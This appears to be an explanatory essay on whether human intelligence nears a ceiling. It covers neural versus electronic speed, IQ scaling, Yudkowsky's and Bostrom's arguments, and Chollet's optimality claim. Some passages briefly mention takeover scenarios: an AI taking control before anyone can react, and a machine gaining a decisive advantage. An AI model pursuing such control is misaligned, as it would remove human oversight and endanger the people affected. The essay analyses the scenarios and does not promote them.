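# Thinking speed, human differences in intelligence, and whether cognition has a ceiling

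## What the question asks and how thinking is measured

Human brains are slow compared with electronics, which raises the question of whether their speed limits what a thinker can achieve, and what a faster thinker would gain. People also differ a good deal in how well they reason, learn and remember. A second question is whether these differences show that thinking levels off not far above the best humans, or whether the best humans are only the best so far.

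Psychologists have worked on pieces of both questions for more than a century. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) became interested more recently, because much in their field depends on superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* divides the forecaster's problem into how much more capable than humans an AI could become and how easily, in time and resources, it could get there. An AI that grows strong enough to take control before anyone can react requires very different preparations from one that improves over many decades and never substantially exceeds the human level. In 2010 the researcher Anders Sandberg, quoted in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, noted a lack of models of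 an "intelligence explosion", in which smart machines design smarter ones. He suggested that such a model would need an understanding of superhuman minds, "or at least a way to bound their capacities and growth rates". A ceiling on cognition, if there is one, would provide such a bound.

### What a ceiling could be

People who argue about a ceiling on cognition can mean different things. Some mean a physical limit on the thinker, such as the time signals take to travel, the amount of tissue a skull can hold, or a computer's need for energy and cooling.

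Others mean a task ceiling, the best performance that any thinker could reach on a task with the information available. Noughts and crosses has a very low ceiling, since a child who has learnt the game properly never loses and no thinker could do better against a sound opponent. When guessing the tosses of a fair coin, the ceiling is half the guesses right in the long run. The other half are irreducible error, the error that even the best possible predictor would make because the available information does not determine the outcome.

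A ceiling can also be a point past which more ability changes little in the world, because something other than thinking limits progress. A drug trial that must follow patients for five years takes five years, however able its designers are. The milder version is diminishing returns, where each further unit of ability or speed adds less than the one before. Bostrom doubts that humanity has been anywhere near this kind of ceiling. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares its title with his later book, he called human brain power arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization.

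Evidence for one kind of ceiling is often poor evidence for another. If people with extremely high test scores earned no more than people with high ones, we would learn something about what employers pay for, but not how well a mind could think. Likewise, proof that the brain has reached some physical limit would not rule out further gains in chess or physics for a better thinker.

### Speed, and work that many can share

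A serial step is a step of thought that cannot begin until the previous one has finished. Parallel work can be split among many workers or circuits and done at the same time. Ten teachers can mark a pile of exam scripts in about a tenth of the time one would need, but ten mathematicians cannot get the same speedup on a proof in which every line depends on the last.

The distinction underlies the forms of superintelligence that Bostrom set out in his 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on tasks that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking, so it can do things that humans in practice cannot, somewhat as humans can do things that other animals cannot. Scientific American's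 *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* illustrates the first two forms with Einstein. A team of Einsteins would be a collective superintelligence, and a mind that arrived at general relativity within an hour of first thinking about the problem would be a speed superintelligence.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to that chapter of the book, considers someone who has to find a fact on the internet quickly. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide suggests from this and similar cases that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, since a group has to spend time communicating and needs a task that can be divided. It raises a possible exception, the variety of knowledge and approaches that a group brings, but partly withdraws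 it because one fast mind could try varied approaches in turn.

Bostrom also holds that each of his forms could eventually lead to the others, even though they differ in what they can do directly. A fast enough mind, for example, could spend its extra time designing a better one. In his 2009 essay for the website Edge, he guessed that better mental architecture and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, might matter more than faster processing and larger memory.

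Psychologists use "speed" in a much narrower sense. Processing speed is how quickly a person completes very simple mental tasks, such as pressing the button beside whichever of several lights has just come on, and it is measured in fractions of a second. Quicker people tend to score somewhat better on intelligence tests. But healthy adults differ little on these tasks compared with the thousandfold or millionfold speedups discussed for machine minds, and a correlation within that small range may not be a good guide to the effects of much larger speedups.

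Speed is convenient to measure because everyone agrees on its units. Two hundred milliseconds is half of four hundred, and it is clear what it would mean for a mind to run ten times faster. Quality of thought has no comparable unit. *Superintelligence 5* remarks that it is not obvious how to multiply quality by any particular factor, and even the best-known attempt to put a number on it runs into this problem.

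### The general factor and the IQ scale

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others that seemed to have little to do with it. The same holds for mental tests. People with large vocabularies tend, on average, to be better at completing visual patterns and at arithmetic. Spearman's explanation was a general factor, or *g*, which contributes to performance on every test alongside abilities particular to each. In symbols, person *i*'s standardized score on test *j* is

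*x*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*g*ᵢ + *s*ᵢⱼ

where *g*ᵢ is the person's standing on the general factor, *λ*ⱼ (the "loading") is how strongly the test depends on it, and *s*ᵢⱼ is everything else. If the leftover parts have nothing in common, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56.

The general factor, *g*, summarizes how people differ from one another. It is not an organ or a quantity in one person's head, and it can't be computed from one person's test results alone. It also differs from an IQ score. Haier (2014) points out in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* that IQ tests estimate *g*, and that some tests depend on it more than others.

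IQ, short for intelligence quotient, was originally a quotient. In 1905, the French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon published a scale that gave a child a mental age. A later formula divided mental age by actual age and multiplied the result by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like a typical eight-year-old scored 133. The formula doesn't work for adults, because being bright at forty doesn't mean reasoning like a typical sixty-year-old.

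Modern test makers therefore work from ranks. They give the test to a large sample, the norm group, and rank the raw scores of people of about the same age. They then find where each rank would fall on a bell-shaped normal curve. If a person's rank lies *z* standard deviations (SDs, the usual unit for the spread of scores around their average) above the middle of that curve, the IQ is 100 + 15*z*. Someone who does better than 84 per cent of the group is one SD up and scores 115. The 15 is a convention, and *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children* mentions scales that use 16 or even 24 points. A person who scores 145 on the 15-point scale would score 172 on a 24-point scale.

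The normal curve then dictates how rare each score must be:

| IQ (SD 15) | SDs above average | People who score this high or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | about 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | about 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | about 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | about 1 in 31,600 |
| 175 | 5 | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | about 1 in 1 billion |

The curve puts roughly one person in eight billion at an IQ of about 195 or higher, so only about one person alive today would be expected to score that high. An "IQ of 10,000", a phrase the AI researcher François Chollet has used in arguing about the limits of intelligence, would lie 660 SDs above average. Read literally, it is the score expected of the top person in a population whose size is a number with more than 94,000 digits. The phrase has no defined meaning as a description of a machine.

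"Twice as intelligent" is also meaningless on the IQ scale, because a ratio needs a true zero and IQ has none. Haier contrasts IQ with inches and litres, and points out that a person with an IQ of 130 is not 30 per cent smarter than a person with an IQ of 100. If test makers had set the average at 500 and kept the standard deviation at 15 points, the same two people would have scored 530 and 500, a difference of 6 per cent, with no change in either of them.

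Even equal differences between IQ scores may not mean the same thing. According to Haier, a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* goes further and argues that the scores are at best ordinal, which means that they rank people without measuring the distances between them. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* makes the usual comparison with the Mohs scale of hardness. That scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones scratch which, but its steps do not stand for equal amounts of hardness. *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* argues that Binet knew his scale did not measure intelligence, but thought it was as good as a measure for practical purposes.

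For practical purposes, knowing how people rank is often enough. IQ scores predict school results and job performance, and a school or an employer needs only a rank. But a rank can't show whether human ability has a ceiling. Test makers chose the shape of the IQ curve, so its thin upper tail isn't evidence that ability is nearing a limit. The curve would look exactly the same if the most able person in the world could solve problems a thousand times harder than the runner-up could.

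Tests are also least reliable at the top of the scale. Every score carries some error, and Haier notes that the error is often larger for high scores than for low ones. One reason is that few people score that high. A norm group of 2,000 would contain two or three people who belong above 145 and most likely nobody above 160, so the test maker has to extrapolate from very little data. Another reason is that if a test has only a few very hard items, one slip or lucky guess can shift a top scorer's result by several points. Psychologists generally doubt reported scores far above 160.

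### Whether minds fall on one line

Popular accounts of superintelligence often place different minds on a single scale. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) asks readers to imagine an extended "IQ" on which rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, the average human 100 and Einstein 200, but warns in capital letters that IQ does not work like this.

Some philosophers think the mistake is more basic than a misuse of IQ. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) follow the philosopher Susan Schneider in rejecting what they call the linear model, the view that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They take intelligence to be the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and no privileged way to sort and weigh them. One formula could give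 a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about as plausible, would give a very different number.

They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and say that AI is likely to be "strange", meaning superhuman in some domains, worse than human in others, and prone to errors that few people would make. Their example is an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that neither an error like this nor a very high IQ score shows how capable a system is overall. A high IQ score goes with broader abilities at most in humans, and we can't assume that it does in machines. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a similar example of an AI with an IQ of 6,455 that might be only a set of special-purpose tricks for answering test questions.

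If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, the idea of a ceiling on intelligence as such is doubtful from the start. They compare the linear model to a mountain path and write that "There is no well-defined summit or three-quarters mark." Their argument is persuasive for comparisons between very different kinds of mind. It is weaker where they rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human intellectual skills correlate poorly with one another, since *g* is based entirely on the positive correlations that Spearman found. But their argument does not need Gardner's view, because a factor that sums up the differences among humans could be real and still be useless for ranking a human against a machine.

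Many people who expect superintelligence accept much of this. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No" and grant that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. They deny that this puts a limit close to the human range, the span of performance from the weakest to the best human. They say animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet humans still far surpass chimpanzees. The comparison shows that large gaps can exist without a single scale, but not that another gap of that size exists above humans.

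Some comparisons between minds don't require a single scale. If one mind does better than another on every task in a list, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, so the arbitrariness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe makes no difference. The weights matter only when each mind does better on some of the tasks. In those cases there may be no correct overall ranking, but the minds can still be compared on each task.

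Researchers have begun to build tests on this pattern. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rated 16,108 test questions on 18 separate scales, including logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale starts at zero, for no demand, and has no upper end. A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand it can cope with, so unlike an IQ it does not depend on who else took the test. One small language model had a level of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It answered 90.5 per cent of questions correctly on a set of school-level problems that typically demand about 2, and 13.3 per cent on a set of olympiad problems where several demands reach 4 or 5. Zhou and colleagues claim that these are true ratio scales, which is a strong claim because the levels come from written rubrics and a language model's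 judgement. The ordering of questions by difficulty is better supported, because success fell steadily as the demands rose.

For a single task the units are often simpler. The error of a temperature forecast is measured in degrees, and a researcher could in principle mark on one scale the error of an average forecaster, the error of the best forecaster, and the lowest error any forecaster could achieve. The gap between the best human and the limit is the room for improvement on that task, and in noughts and crosses it is zero because people can already play perfectly.

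## The view that human minds are far below what is possible

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom all think that the best human minds fall far short of what physics allows. They argue that nerve cells are slow, and that a mind of the same design could think much faster if it ran on quicker hardware. They also think human brains are so alike in design that we can learn very little about the limits of ability by comparing a dull person with a genius. They consider the gap between chimpanzees and people a better guide, where a modest change in the brain went with an enormous change in what the species could do.

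### Slow parts and fast parts

Neurons, or nerve cells, signal by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a list from Bostrom's 2014 book in which he puts the peak firing rate of neurons at about 200 spikes a second. A modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Spikes travel at 120 metres a second or less, whereas processors can exchange signals optically at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second.

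Neurons fire slowly, which limits how many steps the brain can perform in sequence in a given time. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second uses not much more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain compensates by doing many operations in parallel, which works well for recognizing faces but poorly for long multiplication. Many of the most useful algorithms in computer science are also hard to split into parts that run in parallel. Bostrom therefore expects that a mind with both the brain's parallel pattern-matching and a computer's fast serial processing would do many cognitive tasks far more efficiently.

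Slow signals limit how large a mind can be. Suppose any two parts of a mind must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds. A nerve signal travels 60 centimetres in the 5 milliseconds available each way, so a brain that meets this condition can't be much wider than that. Bostrom calculates that an electronic system could meet it and be the size of a dwarf planet. A human brain is less than 20 centimetres long, so its size probably has more to do with the skull and the body's energy supply than with signal speed.

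Fast parts imply a fast mind only if thinking consists of the operations those parts carry out, so that the same operations on faster parts produce the same thoughts sooner. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to do what a particular brain does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which he imagines an emulation that runs 10,000 times faster than a person, reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He also says it would watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours, though a one-metre fall takes just under half a second, which would feel like an hour and a quarter. At a million times human speed, he says, an emulation would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, which is about right, since a million times eight hours is a little over 900 years. In this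 passage Bostrom assumes a working emulation and a computer fast enough to run it at these speeds, and does not derive the speeds from those of neurons or chips.

Yudkowsky and Soares do derive a figure. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they start from transistors that switch billions of times a second and neurons that fire at most a hundred times a second. They then allow 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, for each spike. With a billion switches a second, the sum is

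(1,000,000,000 ÷ 100) ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

so a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person, using transistors that already existed in 2025.

The speed-up depends heavily on the allowance of 1,000 serial steps per spike. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a spike whose strength changes along its route through 999 interactions, each affecting the next. Hundreds of transistors record the strength and have to change state 1,000 times in a row. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this allowance very generous to the brain, but it covers only the information that a spike carries, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They know of no consensus on how many transistors that computation would take, but would be surprised if the shortest possible chain of steps were much longer than a thousand. If each spike actually took 100,000 serial steps, the speed-up would fall to 100.

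The speed-up also depends on how much circuitry the machine has. The brain's neurons, of which there are somewhat fewer than 100 billion, all work at once. A machine keeps the whole speed-up only if it has enough circuits to do the same. With fewer, it has to process the neurons in turn, and it loses more time moving data in and out of memory. The figure of 10,000 is therefore best read as applying to purpose-built hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as a bound on one aspect of what is physically possible, and deny that it predicts how much computation it would take to simulate a neuron. They also write that physics permits minds millions or billions of times faster than ours, but give no calculation for those figures. Bostrom conceded in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of computers, although the best supercomputers were coming within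 the range of plausible estimates.

A mind 1,000 times faster would not necessarily get results 1,000 times sooner. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, written in 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can't do new experiments in physics or biology and have to settle for smaller computer experiments that finish sooner. He guessed that they might make progress 50 times faster. He thought that giving ordinary researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would speed them up by a factor of 5 at most.

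Speed is the easiest advantage to quantify, but there are others. Bostrom points out that human working memory holds only four or five items, and suggests that a mind with room for more might see at a glance relationships that people have to work out laboriously. He also notes that recognizing a cup takes a massive amount of computation but feels effortless because the brain has machinery dedicated to seeing. People have no comparable machinery for engineering or computer programming, but a machine could have it.

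### Einstein and the village idiot

Yudkowsky's best-known picture of the human range comes from his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He first draws a line from the village idiot to Einstein, which is how intelligence looks in everyday life, where people deal only with other people. He then draws a second line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end. The idiot and Einstein are almost together, and the line continues far to the right, where he puts imaginary minds from science fiction, such as a "Jupiter brain", a computer as big as a planet. He admits that reasoning from fiction is a fallacy, but thinks the exercise helps people imagine minds beyond the human range.

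The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". He and Yudkowsky may have had different scales in mind. Yudkowsky's line represents distance between brain designs, and he thinks that at most minor genetic differences separate Einstein from the village idiot. If the line instead represents what each of them could work out, there is good reason to put Einstein far from both the idiot and the chimpanzee, since neither would ever have arrived at general relativity. Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, has made a similar objection, that people's performance varies widely on many tasks.

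Yudkowsky's drawing places Einstein and the village idiot much closer to each other than to a mouse. He supports this by listing brain parts the two men share, including a hippocampus and a cerebellum. But mice have those parts too, so the list can't show that the men are much closer to each other than to a mouse.

Yudkowsky argues from evolution that minds far better than ours are possible. Evolution shaped human brains for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and he finds it remarkable that anyone managed to do physics with one, a feat he compares to building the fastest car ever made out of jelly. He also calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month. This calculation ignores the work that leads up to an insight, so it is a poor estimate of what a better mind would do. The argument from evolution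 is more persuasive, because there was never much selection for the ability to do physics.

Bostrom's 2014 book also argues that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilization. If our ancestors had been clever enough to start one much earlier, they would have done so. This argument does not establish how much more intelligent than humans a mind could be.

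### Why people must share the same machinery

The stronger support for placing Einstein beside the village idiot comes from genetics, and Yudkowsky sets it out in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). A complex adaptation is biological machinery, such as a wing, that needs many genes working together. Natural selection has to build it gene by gene. Suppose gene B is useful only in a body that also carries gene A. While A is rare, B usually ends up in bodies where it does nothing, so selection hardly favours it. Once nearly everyone has A, B can spread until nearly everyone has both, and a gene C that depends on them can then begin to spread.

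Sexual reproduction breaks up any combination of genes that has not spread in this way, because each child receives only half of each parent's genes. If a piece of machinery needs *n* genes, and each is independently present in a fraction *p* of the population, then a fraction *pⁿ* of people have the full set. In Yudkowsky's example, six genes are each present in 10 per cent of the population, so one person in a million has all six. His reply to Chollet uses ten genes, each present in half the population, and about one person in a thousand has them all. Even someone with the full set would pass on only some of it. So a genius can't owe his ability to a complex mental organ that other people lack. Yudkowsky allows that Einstein may have been lucky in a dozen small ways, like a bird with slightly smoother feathers on the same wings as every other bird. He makes one exception, for differences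 between the sexes, where selection can pull in opposite directions.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) applied the argument to personality in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. They concluded that inherited psychological differences are mostly differences of degree in the components of mechanisms that everyone shares. They attributed these differences to random mutation or to a side effect of selection for biochemical variety, which helps protect against disease.

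Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay found weak points in its biology. One noted that B can spread even when only 20 per cent of the population carries A, provided that B does no harm on its own. B's average advantage is then a fifth of what it would be if everyone carried A, so it spreads more slowly. The same commenter pointed out that some species maintain several distinct forms because a trait can be advantageous while it is rare but not once it is common. These objections weaken Yudkowsky's claim that complex adaptations are *necessarily* universal more than they weaken the milder claim that people share nearly all of their complex mental machinery.

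Even the milder claim does not imply that people perform alike, because small differences in how reliably the same mental machinery works can compound over many steps. Someone who gets each step of an argument right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step argument without error in about 82 per cent of attempts, compared with 12 per cent for someone who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time.

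The genetics does support Yudkowsky's claim that the differences among people set no bound on intelligence. If all humans are variations on one design, the best human shows roughly how well that design can work, and other designs might do much better. But similar minds could cluster just below a ceiling as easily as far below one, so the claim that there is room above human intelligence needs other evidence.

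### The comparison with chimpanzees

Some of the evidence offered for this view comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky says the two species share 95 per cent of their genetic material, yet only humans have walked on the Moon. Bostrom infers that minor changes in brain volume and wiring can have major consequences, and that the far greater changes possible in machines will probably have more profound ones. Volume can't be the whole explanation, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of ours. Yudkowsky also takes the growth of our ancestors' brains over the last few million years as a sign of increasing returns to brain size.

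He also uses the comparison to test arguments for a ceiling. Anyone who infers a limit from the achievements of the cleverest humans has to explain why the same reasoning, applied to the cleverest chimpanzees, would not have ruled out a Moon landing. This is a good reply to anyone whose only evidence for a limit is that no human has exceeded it.

The comparison with chimpanzees fits awkwardly with the drawing of Einstein and the village idiot. If modest biological changes can have vast effects, the small differences between two people might have large effects too. Yudkowsky can answer that humans presumably differ from chimpanzees by whole complex adaptations, while people do not differ from one another in that way. But then the comparison shows that new machinery matters, which supports the prospect of a better-designed mind more than that of a human-like mind that merely runs faster.

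A rival explanation attributes much of the gap to culture. *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, an essay on the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams's website, contrasts this with the explanation from intelligence, represented by Yudkowsky. Ten thousand years ago, the height of chimpanzee culture was fishing for termites with twigs, and it still is. In less time than that, humans went from stone tools to spacecraft. Human brains can't have changed much in that time, so most of the increase must have come from knowledge that people built up and passed on. On this account, comparing a rocket with a twig mostly compares the knowledge each species has accumulated, and exaggerates the difference between an individual human mind and an individual chimpanzee mind.

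One of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples fits this explanation rather well. They cite the Spanish conquistadors to show that groups can turn relatively small advantages into dominance without any significant difference in their brains. The Spaniards' advantages included ships, steel and horses, all inherited from earlier generations, and smallpox and local allies also helped them.

One answer is that culture depends on biology. The World Economic Forum's *This is the impact that culture has had on our evolution* (2017) attributes humanity's technology to cumulative culture, in which improvements build up over time, and says this requires a copying accuracy that only humans can manage. Joseph Henrich, a leading theorist of cultural evolution, told Harvard Magazine (2023) that natural selection specifically favoured our cultural capacities, which were not simply a by-product of intelligence.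 He believes that genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years. Exposure to human culture is not enough by itself. In the early 1930s Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son for nine months, and she never learnt to speak.

So a biological difference did open the gap. But if that difference was mainly in the ability to learn from others, humans have already crossed that threshold, and a cleverer mind would not get the same benefit again.

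Chollet based his version of the objection on reports that children who grow up without human company never develop normal intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the part of the brain that handles vision does not develop properly without light either, even though genes probably supply much of its structure. A species comes to rely on whatever its surroundings always provide, so these children's fate is not evidence of how much human ability is stored in culture. He also used the example of the board game Go. Human masters learn from a vast record of past games and from stronger players, and he doubts that even the most talented person could reinvent enough of the game alone to beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind, reached a level far above any human after three days of playing against itself, without studying human games. A machine can therefore sometimes do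 without accumulated human knowledge. However, Go is an easy case, unlike drug testing, because a program can play millions of games quickly and the winner is always clear.

Bostrom's list of digital advantages suggests a better answer, which holds even if culture explains most of the gap. A human child has to learn from scratch what its parents knew, but a copy of a program starts with everything the original had learnt. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI that regularly pool their memories, so that each knows whatever any of them learnt in the past hour. If accurate transmission made humans so successful, minds that transmit knowledge far more accurately might surpass us for the same reason. Bostrom adds that such minds must store what they know in a common format, which he does not expect the first brain emulations to do.

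### What the view predicts

If this view is right, machines should go well beyond the best humans on most tasks that matter, including scientific research, engineering and strategic planning. The view is compatible with exceptions for tasks on which people are already close to the task ceiling. Yudkowsky accepts that the speed of light and the supply of matter and usable energy set outer limits, but he thinks these limits are far above the human level. Yudkowsky and Soares think that strong superiority on just one or two dimensions might be enough to give a machine a decisive advantage.

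If Einstein and the village idiot are as close together in intelligence as the drawing shows, a machine that improves steadily should take little time to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. The view would be less plausible if machines reached the level of the best specialists on one task after another and then stalled there, even though better performance was still possible.

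## The view that human thought is already near a limit

In July 2026 the economist Noah Smith wrote on his blog Noahpinion that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old open problem in mathematics, but everyday life had hardly changed. People still drove to work and sat at computers, and productivity was growing at a decent but unspectacular rate. Smith discusses two explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks, such as governance, that slow everything down however capable AI becomes. Others suspect that intelligence has diminishing returns, perhaps because human thinking is already close to the best possible.

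If human thinking is close to the best possible, nobody can build a much better thinker. If ability is seldom what holds people back, somebody might build one, but it would have to wait for the same permits and experiments as everyone else. These two claims are easy to confuse because both imply that a more intelligent machine would disappoint, but an argument for one usually does little to support the other. Chollet argued in 2017 that brains are not the bottleneck, and in 2026 that intelligence has an optimum.

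### A ball that is already nearly round

Chollet argued for an optimum in a series of posts in March 2026, which Noahpinion quotes at length. He writes that "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," and thinks it is a mistake to picture intelligence as something that can grow without end, like height. The blogger Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, explains the ratio as how efficiently a thinker turns experience into models that also work in new situations. If two learners end up equally good, the more intelligent one is the one who needed fewer examples.

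If the best possible learner would need *b* examples to master something and a person needs *n*, the ratio *b*/*n* measures the person's efficiency and can't exceed 1. When *b* is 10, someone who needs 1,000 examples has a ratio of 0.01 and could in principle become a hundred times more efficient, while someone who needs 12 has a ratio of 0.83 and could become only a fifth more efficient.

Chollet thinks clever people are more like the learner who takes 12, though he grants they aren't quite at the bound. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. One measure of roundness compares an object's surface area with that of a sphere of the same volume. A cube scores 0.81 out of 1 and a football stitched from 32 flat panels scores 0.97, so the football can be made at most about 3 per cent rounder.

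Chilson and Schwitzgebel also deny that intelligence is like height, but they think no single number can represent it. A conversion ratio is a single number with a maximum of 1. The existence of that maximum doesn't show how close people are to it. In his 2017 reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky had already warned against reasoning that anything with a limit must be harmless. A supernova, for example, has a finite temperature but would still kill someone in a fireproof suit.

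Chollet therefore needs evidence that the human ratio is high, and there isn't much. Towell accepts that people learn remarkably well from few examples, and cites their score of about 85 per cent on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test this. But the score is the share of puzzles people solved, which doesn't show how they compare with an ideal learner, and Chollet meant the puzzles to be solvable by people.

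Chollet's 2017 essay offers tentative biological evidence for a limit. He wrote that people with very high IQs are more prone to certain mental illnesses, and suggested this may be because their brains are under strain. Whether they are more prone is disputed. Yudkowsky replied that even if they are, any biological system is more likely to break down outside its usual range. He would expect the cleverest chimpanzees to have more neurological trouble than typical ones, but that would not mean chimpanzees are near the ultimate limit of intelligence.

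### Best at which problems?

The "no free lunch" theorem states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when results are averaged over all possible problems. Chollet used it in 2017 to argue that general intelligence does not exist. Towell uses it against Chollet's later claim, arguing that if a method can only be the best for a particular mix of problems, human thinking may be nearly perfect for the problems our ancestors faced and poor for others.

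Some coin-tossing examples in Yudkowsky's reply show how this can happen. Laplace's rule of succession predicts the next toss of a coin whose bias is unknown. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads at

(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

If every bias was equally likely at the start, no other rule makes better use of the tosses than Laplace's, so a genius who watched the same tosses would learn no faster than someone using the rule. For a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the rule's estimate will probably reach around three-quarters in the first dozen tosses and be near 73 per cent after a couple of hundred.

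Now suppose the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails. After twelve tosses the rule puts the chance of heads at 5/14, or 36 per cent, and its estimate approaches one in three as the pattern continues. A person soon sees the pattern and is almost certain that the next toss will be heads. The rule is still the best possible one for simple biased coins, but it could be much improved for a world that also contains patterns.

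Yudkowsky thinks people are in the same position at a higher level. He ranks Solomonoff induction above them. This is an ideal method that considers every pattern a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, though no real computer could carry it out. The dispute over Chollet's ball therefore depends on how many useful patterns humans can't find, and how many of those a machine could find with a realistic amount of computation.

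### Whether tools make up the difference

Chollet concedes that machines will have advantages apart from the conversion ratio. They will process information faster, hold any number of things in working memory and recall everything perfectly. He adds that people can mostly get these advantages too, through "externalized cognitive tools" such as notes, books and computers.

He is plainly right about recall, since written notes preserve what a person might forget. Working memory is harder to outsource. Towell points out that someone can write 500 variables in a notebook and look up any of them, but can still only think about how a handful relate at a time. Those 500 variables form 124,750 pairs, even before counting larger groups. The notebook's owner will not see a pattern that appears only when all the variables are considered together.

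Towell's main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. The shape depends on how hundreds or thousands of units in a chain all affect one another at once. Researchers had worked on the problem for decades, using supercomputers and all that was known of biology and chemistry, and AlphaFold did far better. Chollet can fairly answer that AlphaFold learnt from a large archive of structures that laboratories had already determined. Because it needed so many examples, its success is not evidence of a better conversion ratio than ours, but it does show that a system with an unimpressive ratio can do much better than people because of its other advantages.

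Chollet could also count AlphaFold as a tool, since people built it and use it, but then his claim would no longer be about human thinking. A beginner with a good chess program can beat the world champion, but that doesn't mean beginners play chess near the limit. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor openly compare AI with people who have AI's help, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. That may be the right comparison for someone deciding how to organize work, but it doesn't show how much of the thinking the people would be doing.

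### Tasks with little left to predict

Smith recalls on Noahpinion that he had raised a similar possibility a year before his July essay. He suggested that people are highly specialized in a few kinds of thinking, such as finding patterns in sparse data and putting them into words, and may have come close to the theoretical maximum in those. Terence Tao sounds superhuman to him when discussing mathematics, but would sound like a fairly clever ordinary person when discussing where to have lunch. Smith doubts that a machine would ever do much better on that subject. But choosing where to have lunch is easy, so a conversation about it can't reveal more ability than the choice requires.

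Smith expects a maximum because a thinker can extract only as much information from data as the data contain, and measurements are always limited. In chaotic systems, even an enormous improvement in measurement extends forecasts only a little. If a small error doubles every two days, measurements 1,000 times as accurate let a forecaster see only about 20 days further ahead, since it takes about ten doublings to multiply an error by 1,000. Smith presents all this as a possibility and says that we don't know yet.

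Narayanan and Kapoor make a firmer claim in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay describes AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity, and calls the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. In a passage that Smith quotes, they argue that human limitations are serious enough for AI to far surpass people, as it did in chess, in relatively few real tasks. In many others, they think, the irreducible error is high and people's error rates are already close to it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers have begun to test both predictions.

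The argument depends on two claims, that elections are decided partly by accidents no one could foresee and that the best forecasters have removed every other source of error. The first is widely accepted, but the second doesn't follow from it. If the best forecasters were wrong 30 per cent of the time and a perfect forecaster would be wrong 20 per cent of the time, a third of their mistakes would be avoidable.

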